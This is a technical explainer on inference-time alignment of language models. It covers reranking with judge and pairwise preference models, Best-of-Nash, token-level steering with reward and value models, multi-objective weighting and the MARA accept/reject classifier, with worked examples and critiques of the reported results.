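A judge model is a general language model that receives the prompt, one or more responses and written criteria. It can reason in text before it gives a verdict, for example by redoing a calculation. It needs no preference data, although developers can fine-tune one on graded examples. They can change the criteria by editing the judge's prompt.

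Judges can be sensitive to irrelevant features, such as which response comes first. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, use a judge to evaluate their results, and their precautions would suit a reranker too. They prompt the judge to disregard length, order and stylistic flourishes. They query it twice per pair, swapping the responses the second time, and record a draw if the verdicts conflict. The judge answers with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning.

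A pairwise preference model takes two responses as input and outputs the probability that people would prefer the first. It can learn from the same labelled pairs as a scalar reward model. Choosing the best of n responses takes n − 1 comparisons in a knockout tournament, or n(n−1)/2 (2,016 for n = 64) if every response is compared with every other.

| Design | Reads at once | Training data | Runs for n responses |
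|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | One response | Pairs with a preferred response | n |
| Judge model | One or more responses, plus criteria | None required; graded examples optional | n for separate grades, more for comparisons |
| Pairwise preference model | Two responses | Pairs with a preferred response | n − 1 to n(n−1)/2 |

Labels on single responses can also train a comparator. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, assume that developers draw several responses to each training prompt from the reference model and mark each one good or bad. Their procedure learns from these marks to compare pairs of responses, then runs a tournament among new candidates. They also establish when any method can succeed with such data.

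If the class of rewards being considered contains a rule for every way of deciding which response is good and which is bad in each of a set of response pairs, then seeing the labels of some pairs doesn't help predict the others. Learning is possible if and only if there is a limit to how large such a set can be. This result assumes that the true reward belongs to the class and that every response is either good or bad.

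Hosseini and colleagues compared a scalar and a pairwise scorer. They trained both from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset of helpfulness judgements, and drew 128 responses per prompt from an 8B Llama 3 model with SFT. A random candidate had a win rate of 47% against the dataset's human-preferred response. Best-of-n with the scalar model raised this to 64%, and selection with the pairwise model raised it to 68%. The four-point gap is modest, given that the paper's main evaluations use only 100 prompts per dataset. The pairwise system also used a different selection rule, so the scorer's design may not explain the whole gap.

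### Preferences that run in a circle

A single score puts responses in one order, but a group's preferences may not fit any single order. Suppose three answers explain why the sky is blue: one short, one detailed and one built on an analogy. Readers rank them as follows.

| Share of readers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Short | Detailed | Analogy |
| 35% | Analogy | Short | Detailed |
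| 25% | Detailed | Analogy | Short |

Each reader ranks the three answers consistently, but the majority preferences form a cycle. 75% of readers prefer the short answer to the detailed one, 65% prefer the detailed answer to the analogy, and 60% prefer the analogy to the short answer. No three scores can reproduce these preferences, because the short answer would have to score higher than the detailed one, the detailed one higher than the analogy, and the analogy higher than the short answer.

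A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives the short answer the highest score because it wins the most comparisons overall. The model predicts that about 57% of readers prefer the short answer to the analogy, when in fact 60% prefer the analogy, and more data would not correct this error.

Hosseini and colleagues instead treat selection as a game in which two players each choose a response and try to have theirs preferred. Their algorithm, Best-of-Nash, draws n responses, obtains a preference probability for every pair and solves a linear program. The solution gives each candidate a probability of being chosen, and these probabilities maximize the win rate against the strongest opposing candidate. They form a Nash equilibrium strategy, which neither player can improve on if the other also uses it. The algorithm then picks a response at random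 according to these probabilities.

The equilibrium is to return the short answer 30% of the time, the detailed one 20% and the analogy 50%. Each of the three answers wins exactly half the time against this mixture. If a policy always returned the short answer, 60% of readers would prefer the analogy.

The guarantee comes with a lower win rate against the reference model. If that model gives each answer a third of the time, the short answer wins 55% of comparisons with a random draw, while the equilibrium wins 50%. Neither method identifies which kind of reader is asking, but the single score is better for beating the reference model on average, and the equilibrium is better for avoiding a response that most people would swap for another candidate.

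Hosseini and colleagues prove that their method's loss is at most proportional to the preference model's error times a coverage coefficient, and that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. But this coefficient is 1 divided by the probability of the least likely response. For 100-token responses it is extremely large, so the guarantee puts almost no limit on the loss for real text.

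In experiments with 64 responses from the same Llama 3 model and an 8B preference model, Best-of-Nash raised the win rate against the datasets' reference answers from 62.9% to 73.5% on summaries of Reddit posts, from 44.1% to 68.8% on HelpSteer2, and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback, a set of varied instructions. On the summaries, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters did about as well.

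As a control, the researchers used the same pairwise probabilities but returned the response with the highest average win rate against the other candidates. This rule achieved most of the gain without computing an equilibrium, reaching 72.5%, 67.9% and 45.7%, within about three points of Best-of-Nash each time. In 73.8% of the sets of 64 responses they examined, the response with the highest average also beat every other candidate individually, so both rules returned it. Circular preferences among the top responses can have occurred in at most the remaining 26.2%, and some of these may reflect the preference model's errors rather than real disagreement among people.

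## Scoring candidate tokens with a reward or value model

Best-of-n needs a good response to turn up whole in one of its draws. Token-level steering builds the response one choice at a time, so the scorer has to evaluate text that isn't finished. Call the answer so far, with or without a candidate token on the end, a prefix. One step goes like this:

1. The reference model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software keeps the k most likely.
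2. The software appends each of the k tokens to the answer so far, and the scorer gives each resulting prefix a number.
3. Each candidate gets a total, log(probability) + beta × score.
4. The software takes the candidate with the highest total, or draws one at random with weights exp(total), which equal probability × exp(beta × score).

Suppose the answer begins "The sky is blue because", k is 4 and beta is 2.

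| Token | Probability | Score | Total | Chance in a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 21% |
| the | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 29% |
| of | 0.15 | 0.6 | −0.70 | 8% |
| air | 0.06 | 1.9 | 0.99 | 42% |

"Air" has the highest total. With beta at 1 it would lose to "it", −0.91 to −0.19.

The weights in step 4 look like those of the tilted distribution, but here they are easy to normalise because there are only k of them. How closely the finished responses follow the tilted distribution depends on what the scores mean.

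### Whole-response rewards on unfinished text

The easiest scorer to obtain is an existing reward model. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applied an ordinary reward model, trained on comparisons of complete responses, to every prefix. The reference model was LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the preferred responses in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. With 10 candidates per step and beta at 1.5, always choosing the candidate with the highest total raised the average reward by 19.6% over greedy decoding. GPT-4 rated the steered responses at least as good as the unsteered ones 64.3% of the time.

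Neither figure is strong evidence. The same reward model was used to steer generation and to measure the gain, and a percentage change in reward means little because reward has no natural zero. The GPT-4 figure counts ties as wins for ARGS. The effect of beta is more informative. Average reward rose with beta up to a point and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that strong steering favours short-term reward, as one would expect if a prefix's score only loosely predicts the finished response's score. Raising k from 10 to 40 made little difference.

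Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that the scores of prefixes can be arbitrary. The Bradley-Terry loss for complete responses contains only the scores of complete responses, so training doesn't constrain the scores of prefixes. For example, a reward model that gives the correct reward to every finished answer and 0 to every unfinished one fits the training data perfectly. But in step 3 it adds the same amount to every unfinished candidate, so it doesn't steer the reference model until the last token.

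The theorem concerns what the loss permits, but a real network processes prefixes and complete responses with the same weights, so it will probably give a low score to a half-written answer that is already rude. ARGS also beat unsteered sampling in Rashid and colleagues' tests. But developers who use a whole-response reward model to score prefixes are relying on a side effect of its training.

### Training a scorer on prefixes

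Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, had trained a scorer on unfinished text even before ARGS appeared. Their method, RAD, starts from texts with a label between 0 and 1, such as a human rating of how toxic a comment is. The scorer must predict the label of the whole text from each of its prefixes. For a text of l tokens, the loss is

sum over t of t × (score of the first t tokens − label)² / (1 + 2 + … + l).

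In a three-token text, the three squared errors have weights of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so an error counts more the closer the text is to complete. RAD's scorer processes text only from left to right, so it can reuse its earlier computation at each step.

Deng and Raffel fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on 2 million labelled comments and used it to steer GPT-2 Large. For each prompt, they drew 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and recorded the highest toxicity score. The average of these scores across prompts was lower for RAD than for any other method they compared, including several that retrain the model, though stronger steering made the text somewhat less fluent. Toxicity suits this approach because a single word can make a text toxic, whereas it is often hard to tell from the first 20 tokens of an answer whether it will be helpful.

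Controlled decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, gives a prefix's score an exact meaning. The value V of a prefix is the average reward of the responses that the reference model would write from there. They train the value model with either of two losses. The first, CD-FUDGE, is named after Yang and Klein's classifier. The reference model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and every prefix of that response gets the final reward as its target:

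½ × sum over t of (V(first t tokens) − reward of the complete response)².

Any single target can be far from the average, but minimizing squared error moves the prediction towards the mean of all the targets for that prefix. If a prefix leads to a reward of 6 half the time and −6 the other half, the loss is lowest when the prediction is 0. Mudgal and colleagues proved that, under regularity conditions, training on these noisy targets converges to a stationary point of the loss that uses the true averages as targets.

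CD-Q, the second loss, has the same form but a different target. For an unfinished prefix, the target is

sum over next tokens z of p(z) × V(prefix followed by z),

where p(z) is the reference model's probability. Only a finished response has the actual reward as its target, and over the course of training this information spreads back to earlier prefixes. CD-Q can learn from stored responses that another model wrote. The drawback is that an error in a later value becomes part of the target for an earlier one.

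Value models trained with either loss retain only part of what the reward model learned. On held-out pairs of complete responses, the reward model agreed with human judges 70.9% of the time, compared with 62.9% for the CD-FUDGE value model and 63.1% for the CD-Q value model.

PARGS, a method by Rashid and colleagues, keeps the comparisons but applies them to prefixes. It cuts both responses in a pair to their first i tokens and assumes that the preferred response also has the better prefix. For each length i, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, computed from the scores of the two prefixes instead of the complete responses.

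Given unlimited data, the difference between two prefixes' scores then gives the probability that a response starting with one beats a response starting with the other. This probability depends on the responses in the preference dataset, not on what the reference model would write. PARGS still does not reproduce RLHF. Rashid and colleagues proved that each step samples from a ratio of two different tilted distributions, one over prefixes of i tokens and the other over prefixes of i − 1. They accept this so that the method can run in reasonable time.

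A year later, largely the same group criticised PARGS in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a dataset of three comparisons in which the best response beats a mediocre one, and the mediocre one beats two bad ones that open with the same words as the best. That shared opening wins only one of its three comparisons against the mediocre response's opening, so PARGS learns a win probability of 1/3 for it and steers away from the best response.

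Their replacement, FaRMA, makes a prefix worth as much as its best continuation. It alternates the usual Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses with

½ × (V(prefix) − max over next tokens z of V(prefix followed by z))²

on prefixes of preferred responses. To make the maximum affordable, FaRMA's network outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary in one run, which also saves time when it is steering. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, no prefix can score higher than one that leads to the best response. With a real network, the maximum of tens of thousands of noisy estimates tends to be too high.

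*GenARM* (2024) gets its token scores from a second language model. If g is that model's probability for a token given the text before it, a response's reward is

r(response) = sum over t of log g(token t).

*PARM* (2025), a later paper in the same line, describes training g on ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, so that preferred responses become more probable under g than rejected ones. The trained g gives a score for each token, and at each step the software samples in proportion to p(token) × g(token)^beta, where p is the reference model's probability. For example, if the reference model gives "it" 0.50 and "air" 0.06, while g gives them 0.05 and 0.60, then with beta at 1 the products are 0.025 and 0.036, and "air" becomes the more likely choice.

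### What is a prefix worth?

These methods differ in how they value a prefix, as well as in how they are trained. Rashid and colleagues illustrate this with two prefixes. Prefix A leads to a response with reward 6 or one with reward −6, each with a 50% chance under the reference model. Prefix B always leads to a reward of 4. Controlled decoding values A at 0 and B at 4, so it ranks B higher, whereas FaRMA values A at 6 and B at 4, so it ranks A higher.

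They object to the average because it depends on the reference model. That is the model one is trying to improve, so in their view its habits should not determine what a prefix is worth. But RLHF's objective has a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and under that objective its habits do matter. The value that follows from the objective is

soft value = (1/beta) × log(average of exp(beta × reward)),

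with the average taken over the reference model's continuations. B's soft value is always 4. A's depends on beta:

| Beta | Soft value of A | Preferred prefix |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0 | B |
| 0.1 | 1.70 | B |
| 0.2 | 2.97 | B |
| 0.34 | 4.0 | about equal |
| 0.5 | 4.62 | A |
| 1 | 5.31 | A |
| very large | 6 | A |

So the average and the maximum are the two ends of one scale, and the preference switches at a beta of about 0.34.

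A prefix's value depends on how the rest of the response will be chosen. The average reward is the right measure if the reference model finishes the response unaided, the maximum if every later choice is perfect, and the soft value if steering continues at the same strength. At a beta of 0.1, steering after A raises the chance of the good ending only from 50% to 77%. The average reward is then 3.2, which the KL penalty reduces to 1.7. At a beta of 1, the good ending is almost certain, so A carries almost no risk.

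The maximum also ignores how unlikely the good ending is. If A led to 6 once in a thousand times and to −6 otherwise, its maximum would still be 6, but its soft value at a beta of 1 would be −0.9. With only k candidates per step, the tokens that lead to the 6 might never be among the steered model's choices.

GenARM scores the two prefixes in yet another way. Suppose these three responses are the only ones possible and g fits their rewards exactly, with no rescaling. Then g gives each response a probability proportional to exp(reward), so prefix A gets 88% and prefix B gets 12%. It would favour A at every beta, even if the reference model almost never reached the response with reward 6. Multiplying the reference model's probability for a complete response by g^beta gives the right tilted weight, but normalising at every step, before the rest of the response is known, introduces an error.

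Soft values avoid this problem. When every token's weight is p(token) × exp(beta × soft value), the weights at each step add up to exp(beta × soft value of the prefix before it). Dividing by this sum to get probabilities means that each step multiplies p(token) by the new prefix's exponential factor and divides it by the old one's. Over a complete response, these factors cancel except for exp(beta × final reward) and a constant for the prompt, which gives the tilted distribution. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) state this result for language models in *Q♯* and conclude that steering by average reward, as controlled decoding does, does not in general solve the KL-penalised problem. This doesn't contradict the proof by Mudgal and colleagues, which concerns an objective defined one token at a time.

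Scoring tokens by average reward can also steer too strongly. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model finishes correctly 50% of the time after one token and 10% after another. With beta at 10, the average-reward rule multiplies the first token's odds relative to the second by exp(4), or about 55. The exact factor is about 5, because both tokens still leave a fair chance of success, which later steering can increase.

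In Q♯, Zhou and colleagues train a value model to predict the whole distribution of final rewards from a prefix, not just its mean. The soft value for any beta can be computed from that distribution, so operators can change the strength of steering without retraining. A value model trained only on the reference model's own text may be inaccurate on the different text that steering produces. To address this, the steered model writes the first part of each training response, up to a random point, and the reference model finishes it. The value model trains on the resulting rewards, and the cycle repeats with the improved model steering.

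On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics questions, Q♯ reached higher accuracy than controlled decoding at a smaller KL divergence. Both methods came close to perfect accuracy on an artificial task, in which the model had to find a path through a star-shaped graph. The reference model picked the first node at random and then followed that arm to its end, so the first choice settled the outcome. The similar results are unsurprising, because when a prefix has only one possible reward, the average, the maximum and the soft value are all equal.

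### How the scorers compare

The two papers by Rashid and colleagues report average rewards for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful and harmless dialogue. These rewards come from a different reward model than the scorer used to steer generation. Numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Summaries, GPT-2 Large | Dialogue, Llama-2-7B | Summaries, Llama-3.2-1B | Dialogue, Pythia-2.8B |
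|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | −0.11 | −1.42 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| FaRMA | not tested | not tested | 2.05 | 1.80 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, but the tests used only 50 or 100 prompts and most standard errors are near 0.2. Several of the gaps, including those between ARGS and PARGS on dialogue, are therefore too small to be strong evidence of a difference. Best-of-10 also did better in direct comparisons with PARGS than its scores in the table would suggest. GPT-4 judged PARGS better on 55% of the GPT-2 summaries. On the Llama-2 dialogues, PARGS won 36% of the comparisons, tied 11% and lost the rest.

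Chittepu and colleagues ranked the methods differently. They steered a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. GPT-4o-mini rated controlled decoding with the CD-Q loss highest among the token-level methods, while ARGS and PARGS did poorly. Chittepu and colleagues attributed this result to CD-Q's training on expected future reward. Rashid and colleagues had tested the CD-FUDGE version instead, which may partly explain why their ranking differed. Reward models scored responses from all the token-level methods as less harmful but also less helpful than the unsteered model's. Mudgal and colleagues had likewise found that controlling single tokens improved helpfulness and harmlessness little, and they got much better results by choosing among passages.

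The clearest evidence against using whole-response rewards on prefixes comes from *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares ARGS, two value models of its own and Transfer Q*, which looks several tokens ahead before scoring a candidate. The methods steered two small pretrained models on 100 prompts each from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, and HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. The numbers are average rewards, and higher is better.

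| Scorer | Qwen3-1.7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen3-1.7B, HEx-PHI | Llama-3.2-1B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3.2-1B, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.81 | −6.47 | −17.96 | −21.17 |
| ARGS | −9.57 | −3.51 | −18.05 | −17.34 |
| Transfer Q* | −2.94 | −4.52 | −18.72 | −18.38 |
| Value model, separate targets | 3.13 | 12.99 | −12.43 | −6.37 |
| Value model, aggregate loss | 5.53 | 16.25 | −8.52 | −3.78 |

On everyday instructions, Qwen's responses were much worse with ARGS than without steering, while both value models improved them. ARGS may have done badly partly because Hu and colleagues left beta at 1 in their main experiments instead of tuning it. These rewards range over tens of points, so differences between scores could easily outweigh the reference model's probabilities. The reward model used to evaluate the responses also belongs to the same Skywork series as the one that supplied the training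 rewards, so the two may share errors.

The two value models differ only in their loss. With separate targets, every prefix should predict the reward R of the complete response, as in CD-FUDGE:

average over t of (V(first t tokens) − R)².

The aggregate loss requires only that the predictions be right on average over the response:

((average over t of V(first t tokens)) − R)².

Suppose a four-token response has a reward of 2 and the predictions for its tokens are 1, 4, 0 and 3. The predictions average 2, so the aggregate loss is zero. The loss with separate targets is 2.5, and it would push all four predictions towards 2.

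Hu and colleagues argue that separate targets give every prefix the same credit, whatever it contributed. Their value model trained this way gave nearly constant scores after the first few tokens. To compare this approach with the aggregate loss, they inserted the words "Banana elephant purple." into responses and measured how far those tokens scored below the rest. Halfway through a response, the gap for the Qwen value model was 4.8 standard deviations with the aggregate loss and 1.3 with separate targets. At the start of a response, the gap was larger with separate targets.

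The theory favours separate targets because, with enough samples from the reference model, they lead to the correct average reward. The aggregate loss does not determine the value of any single prefix. Predictions of 8, 0, 0 and 0 would satisfy it just as well, which is a milder form of the problem with ARGS. The aggregate loss's advantage is therefore empirical, and was found on limited data written by other models. The steering results are better evidence than the inserted-words test, which compares different positions in one response, whereas steering needs to compare different tokens at one position.

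Even with the better value model, steering every token was rarely best. Hu and colleagues tried leaving the reference model's next-token distribution unchanged wherever its entropy was low, meaning that a few tokens held most of the probability. In nearly all their tests, quality peaked when the scorer acted on 20% to 80% of tokens. A noisy score seems to do more harm than good at low-entropy steps.

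### Several objectives at once

People want answers to be helpful, harmless and perhaps short, and these aims can conflict. The obvious approach is to train a scorer for each aim and add up their scores with weights:

total = log(probability) + beta × (w1 × score 1 + w2 × score 2).

Operators can change the reward weights for each user without training anything. Mudgal and colleagues adjusted the weights when selecting among candidate passages. Steering for helpfulness and harmlessness alone made responses longer. Adding a length penalty kept them at their original length but lowered their win rate.

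Adding weighted scores is exact when each score is an average reward, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. When each score is the reward of the best continuation, adding them can overestimate the prefix's value, because different aims may have different best continuations. Suppose a prefix can lead to either of two responses, one with 4 points for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the other with 0 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness. With weights of one half, either response earns 2 points in total, but the weighted sum of the best scores is 4. Soft values have the same problem to a lesser degree.

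To combine several aims, GenARM multiplies the reference model's probability by a factor g^(beta × weight) for each aim. This requires one scorer per aim, and if the scorers are trained separately, their scores may conflict. PARM trains a single scorer that keeps separate parameters for each aim and mixes them according to the weights.

*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) makes the weights an input to the scorer. The method turns a short description of each aim into a vector and averages the vectors using the chosen weights. A small module uses this average to rescale and shift the features inside the scorer's network. The weights are drawn at random during training, so the scorer trains on many trade-offs. The loss combines preference labels for each aim with labels for the weighted total.

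One experiment compared how GenARM, PARM and UniARM trade off helpfulness against harmlessness, using 11 settings of the weights and Alpaca-7B as the reference model. The main measure, hypervolume, is the area covered by all combinations of the two scores that at least one setting matches or beats. It was 98 for GenARM, 109 for PARM and 129 for UniARM. When 7B scorers steered a 65B model, the figures were 112, 121 and 132. Reward models supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so the results measure how well each scorer reproduces those models' trade-offs, which may differ from the ones people would make.

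None of this tells an operator which weights to choose. Chittepu and colleagues calculate one from a limit on harm. Their method, LARA, uses a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness, and steers by

reward − lambda × cost.

The operator sets a limit on the average cost. The software samples several responses from the reference model for each of a small set of prompts, scores them, and estimates the average cost of the tilted distribution at different values of the penalty lambda. Because this cost never increases as lambda rises, a binary search can find the smallest lambda that meets the limit.

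Suppose a risky question has three possible answers and beta is 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Cost | Tilted probability, lambda = 0 | Tilted probability, lambda = 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed and harmful | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Careful | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

If the limit on average cost is 0.2, the penalty lambda has to be about 2.7. With a smaller lambda, the average cost exceeds the limit, and a larger one reduces helpfulness to gain more safety than the limit requires.

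The calculation applies to the tilted distribution over complete responses. Best-of-n comes close to that distribution, and it met the limit at the calculated lambda in tests by Chittepu and colleagues. They call the calculated penalty a heuristic for token-level steering, because those methods sample from a different distribution. The limit applies to an average, so it can be met even if a few responses are very harmful, as long as many others are harmless. They trained the cost model only on comparisons, which don't set a zero point, so a given limit has no absolute meaning.

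For the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, the calculated lambda was 0.6. According to the reward models' scores, best-of-n's responses were very harmful at a lambda of 0, and raising lambda from 0.6 to 2 reduced helpfulness while adding little safety. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the same method hardly changed with lambda. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini as a judge, because its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward models. They therefore trust the reward models more. But much of the improvement may also appear only in reward-model scores, and the two explanations are hard to distinguish without human ratings.

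## Small classifiers that accept or reject a token

Reward and value models score candidate tokens on an open-ended scale. A classifier has a simpler output, the probability that a candidate meets some condition, and it can be very small. For example, MARA steers models of up to 8 billion parameters with a network of about 4 million.

### Bayes' rule for the next token

The idea goes back to FUDGE, the method that Yang and Klein used to complete Shakespeare's couplets. Suppose the finished text should have some property a, such as formality. Bayes' rule gives

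P(next token | text so far, a) ∝ P(next token | text so far) × P(a | text so far and next token).

Each candidate token is weighted by the product of two probabilities. The first is the token's probability under the reference model. The second is the probability that the finished text will have the desired property if this token comes next, which a small classifier can learn to predict. Suppose that after "The sky is blue because" the reference model gives "it" a probability of 0.50 and "air" 0.06. The classifier predicts that 10% of answers continuing with "it" and 90% of those continuing with "air" will explain scattering. The products are 0.050 and 0.054, so "air" becomes slightly more likely than "it".

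If the predictions are exact, this procedure samples from the reference model's distribution restricted to texts that have the property. If texts with the property have a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0, the tilted distribution approaches this same restricted distribution as beta grows.

The classifier has to predict how the text will end, which is harder than checking the text so far. In one couplet, the steered line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, "clear" would have fitted the sentence, but the rhyme would have come on the eighth. The steered model wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable.

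To train the classifiers, Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts from GPT2-Medium, cut off the endings and labelled each remaining piece with the properties of the full text. They used separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and the end of a sentence, and added their log-probabilities. This is valid if the three properties are independent given the text so far.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) applies the same factor to text that must follow a formal grammar, such as code. Software can block any token that immediately breaks the grammar, but the permitted tokens may differ in how likely they are to lead to a valid ending. A small learned model estimates that chance from the candidate token and the state of the parser, the program that checks the grammar. The candidate adds information because the parser's state can lag behind the text. After "bv", for instance, the operators bvand, bvlshr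 and bvor are all possible, and the candidate shows which one is coming.

### How MARA selects a token

In *Token-level Accept or Reject*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues keep the small classifier but drop Bayes' rule. MARA generates each token in four steps:

1. The reference model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software truncates the list, by default with top-k 50 and top-p 0.95.
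2. The software sorts the remaining candidates from most to least likely.
3. It runs the classifier on the first candidate. If the output is "accept", the token joins the answer and the process starts again for the next position.
4. If the output is "reject", the software moves on to the next candidate. When only one candidate is left, the software accepts it automatically.

The classifier's input is the reference model's last hidden state, computed from the prompt, the answer so far and the candidate token. This state is the list of numbers that the final layer produces at the newest token, which the model uses to predict the next one. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the list has 4,096 numbers. The classifier has about 4.5 million weights and reduces the list to 1,024 numbers, then to 256, and finally to a choice between accepting and rejecting the candidate.

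The network can be this small because the large model has already processed the text, but the classifier can use only what the final layer retains. Yang and Klein also tested PPLM, an older steering method whose classifiers used the final hidden layer too, and it never completed a couplet correctly. They suspected that information about metre and rhyme was hard to extract from that layer. Signs that an answer is turning harmful are probably easier to extract, because they affect the words the model is likely to write next.

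If the top candidate has a probability of at least 95%, it is the only candidate, and forced acceptance means MARA can't change it. If the classifier rejects every other token on a long list, forced acceptance adds the least likely one to the answer.

### From acceptance chances to token probabilities

The software selects candidate k if the classifier rejects all the earlier candidates and accepts this one. With a_k as the acceptance chance of candidate k,

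P(candidate k) = a_k × (1 − a_1) × (1 − a_2) × … × (1 − a_(k−1)).

Suppose there are three candidates, and the classifier accepts the first with a chance of 0.7 and the second with a chance of 0.6.

| Candidate | Acceptance chance | Calculation | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Third | 1 (forced) | 0.3 × 0.4 × 1 | 0.12 |

The reference model's probabilities set only the order of the candidates and the cut-off, and do not appear in the formula. The result would be the same whether the three tokens had probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 or 0.90, 0.04 and 0.03, as long as the acceptance chances were the same. With FUDGE, by contrast, an unlikely token needs a much better score than a likely one to be selected.

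With the right acceptance chances, MARA can still produce any distribution over the candidates, including the tilted one. For example, acceptance chances of 0.5 and 0.6 would reproduce the probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 exactly. But the classifier has to estimate the right chances from the hidden state, because it does not receive the reference probabilities as input.

### Training the classifier

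Preference data contains judgements of whole responses, not of single tokens, so Zhang and colleagues train the classifier by reinforcement learning. Every choice to accept or reject counts as one decision. Each decision incurs a penalty of

0.1 × KL(MARA's token distribution ‖ reference model's token distribution),

and the last decision in a response also earns

w1 × helpfulness score − w2 × harmfulness score.

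The scores come from two 7-billion-parameter models, a reward model and a cost model. MARA needs these models during training but not when generating responses. The reference probabilities also influence what the classifier learns through the KL penalty, although the selection formula does not include them.

Soft actor-critic trains the classifier, which serves as the actor. A second network, the critic, learns to predict future reward, much as a value model does, so the classifier gets feedback on every decision. The critic makes two predictions, and the classifier trains on the lower one to guard against overestimates. The algorithm also rewards randomness so that the classifier keeps trying both actions. Zhang and colleagues chose it over PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, because several machines can collect decisions in a shared store without waiting for one another.

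The published minimum entropy of 2 cannot be right as stated, since a choice between two actions has an entropy of at most 0.69 nats. The discount factor of 0.99 is also puzzling, because it weakens the signal for the first few tokens, where Lin and colleagues found the largest differences between pretrained and aligned models. It reduces the value of a reward by 1% for each decision before the reward arrives, so a reward 200 decisions away counts for only 13%.

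Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight on the KL penalty from 0.01 to 1. With Llama-3.2-1B, helpfulness scores always ended near 5 and harmfulness scores near −10. They conclude that the method is robust to this setting. Another possibility is that the penalty does little and the cut-off on candidates keeps the text fluent. They tracked only the two scores, not how far the output moved from the reference model's, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

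### Which candidates the classifier accepts

With Llama-3.2-1B as the reference model, the classifier mostly accepted one of the first few candidates.

| Cut-off | First | Second | Third | Top three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k 10, top-p 0.7 | 74.0% | 20.3% | 4.4% | 98.7% |
| Top-k 20, top-p 0.7 | 72.2% | 20.8% | 4.9% | 97.9% |
| Top-k 10, top-p 0.9 | 66.9% | 20.6% | 7.9% | 95.4% |
| Top-k 20, top-p 0.9 | 65.9% | 20.8% | 8.2% | 94.9% |

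Ordinary sampling also picks the second or third token fairly often, so these shares do not show how many tokens the classifier changed.

Multiplying each rank by its share and adding the results gives an average of roughly 1.3 candidates checked per token for the narrowest cut-off and 1.5 for the widest. MARA's default cut-off is wider than any of these, so its average may be higher.

The large model has to process each candidate before the classifier can evaluate it, because the hidden state includes the candidate. This adds little computation for an accepted token, since the same pass through the large model also produces the probabilities for the next position. Only the passes for rejected candidates are wasted. By this reasoning, MARA needs about 1.3 to 1.5 passes per token, compared with one for ordinary generation, although software could process several candidates together.

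### Gains over the unsteered models

Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers for seven models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harm. They tested each one on 199 prompts from that dataset, 700 from BeaverTails and 488 from HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions. A steered response wins if it scores better than the unsteered one on both helpfulness and harmlessness, loses if it scores worse on both, and ties otherwise. The preference rate is wins minus losses, divided by all comparisons, so +20% corresponds to a win rate of 60% if each tie counts as half a win.

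| Reference model | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | +33.7% | +36.9% | +52.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | +39.7% | +35.4% | +62.1% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | +45.2% | +31.7% | +59.4% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | +32.7% | +29.4% | +35.5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | +11.1% | +17.4% | +10.5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | +4.5% | +14.3% | +4.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | +17.1% | +16.0% | +11.1% |

Every result in the table is a gain, but the smallest could be due to chance. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the steered Mistral-7B-v0.2 had 43 wins, 34 losses and 122 ties. The scores also come from the same reward and cost models that trained the classifier, so the table shows that training worked but doesn't show whether people would prefer the answers.

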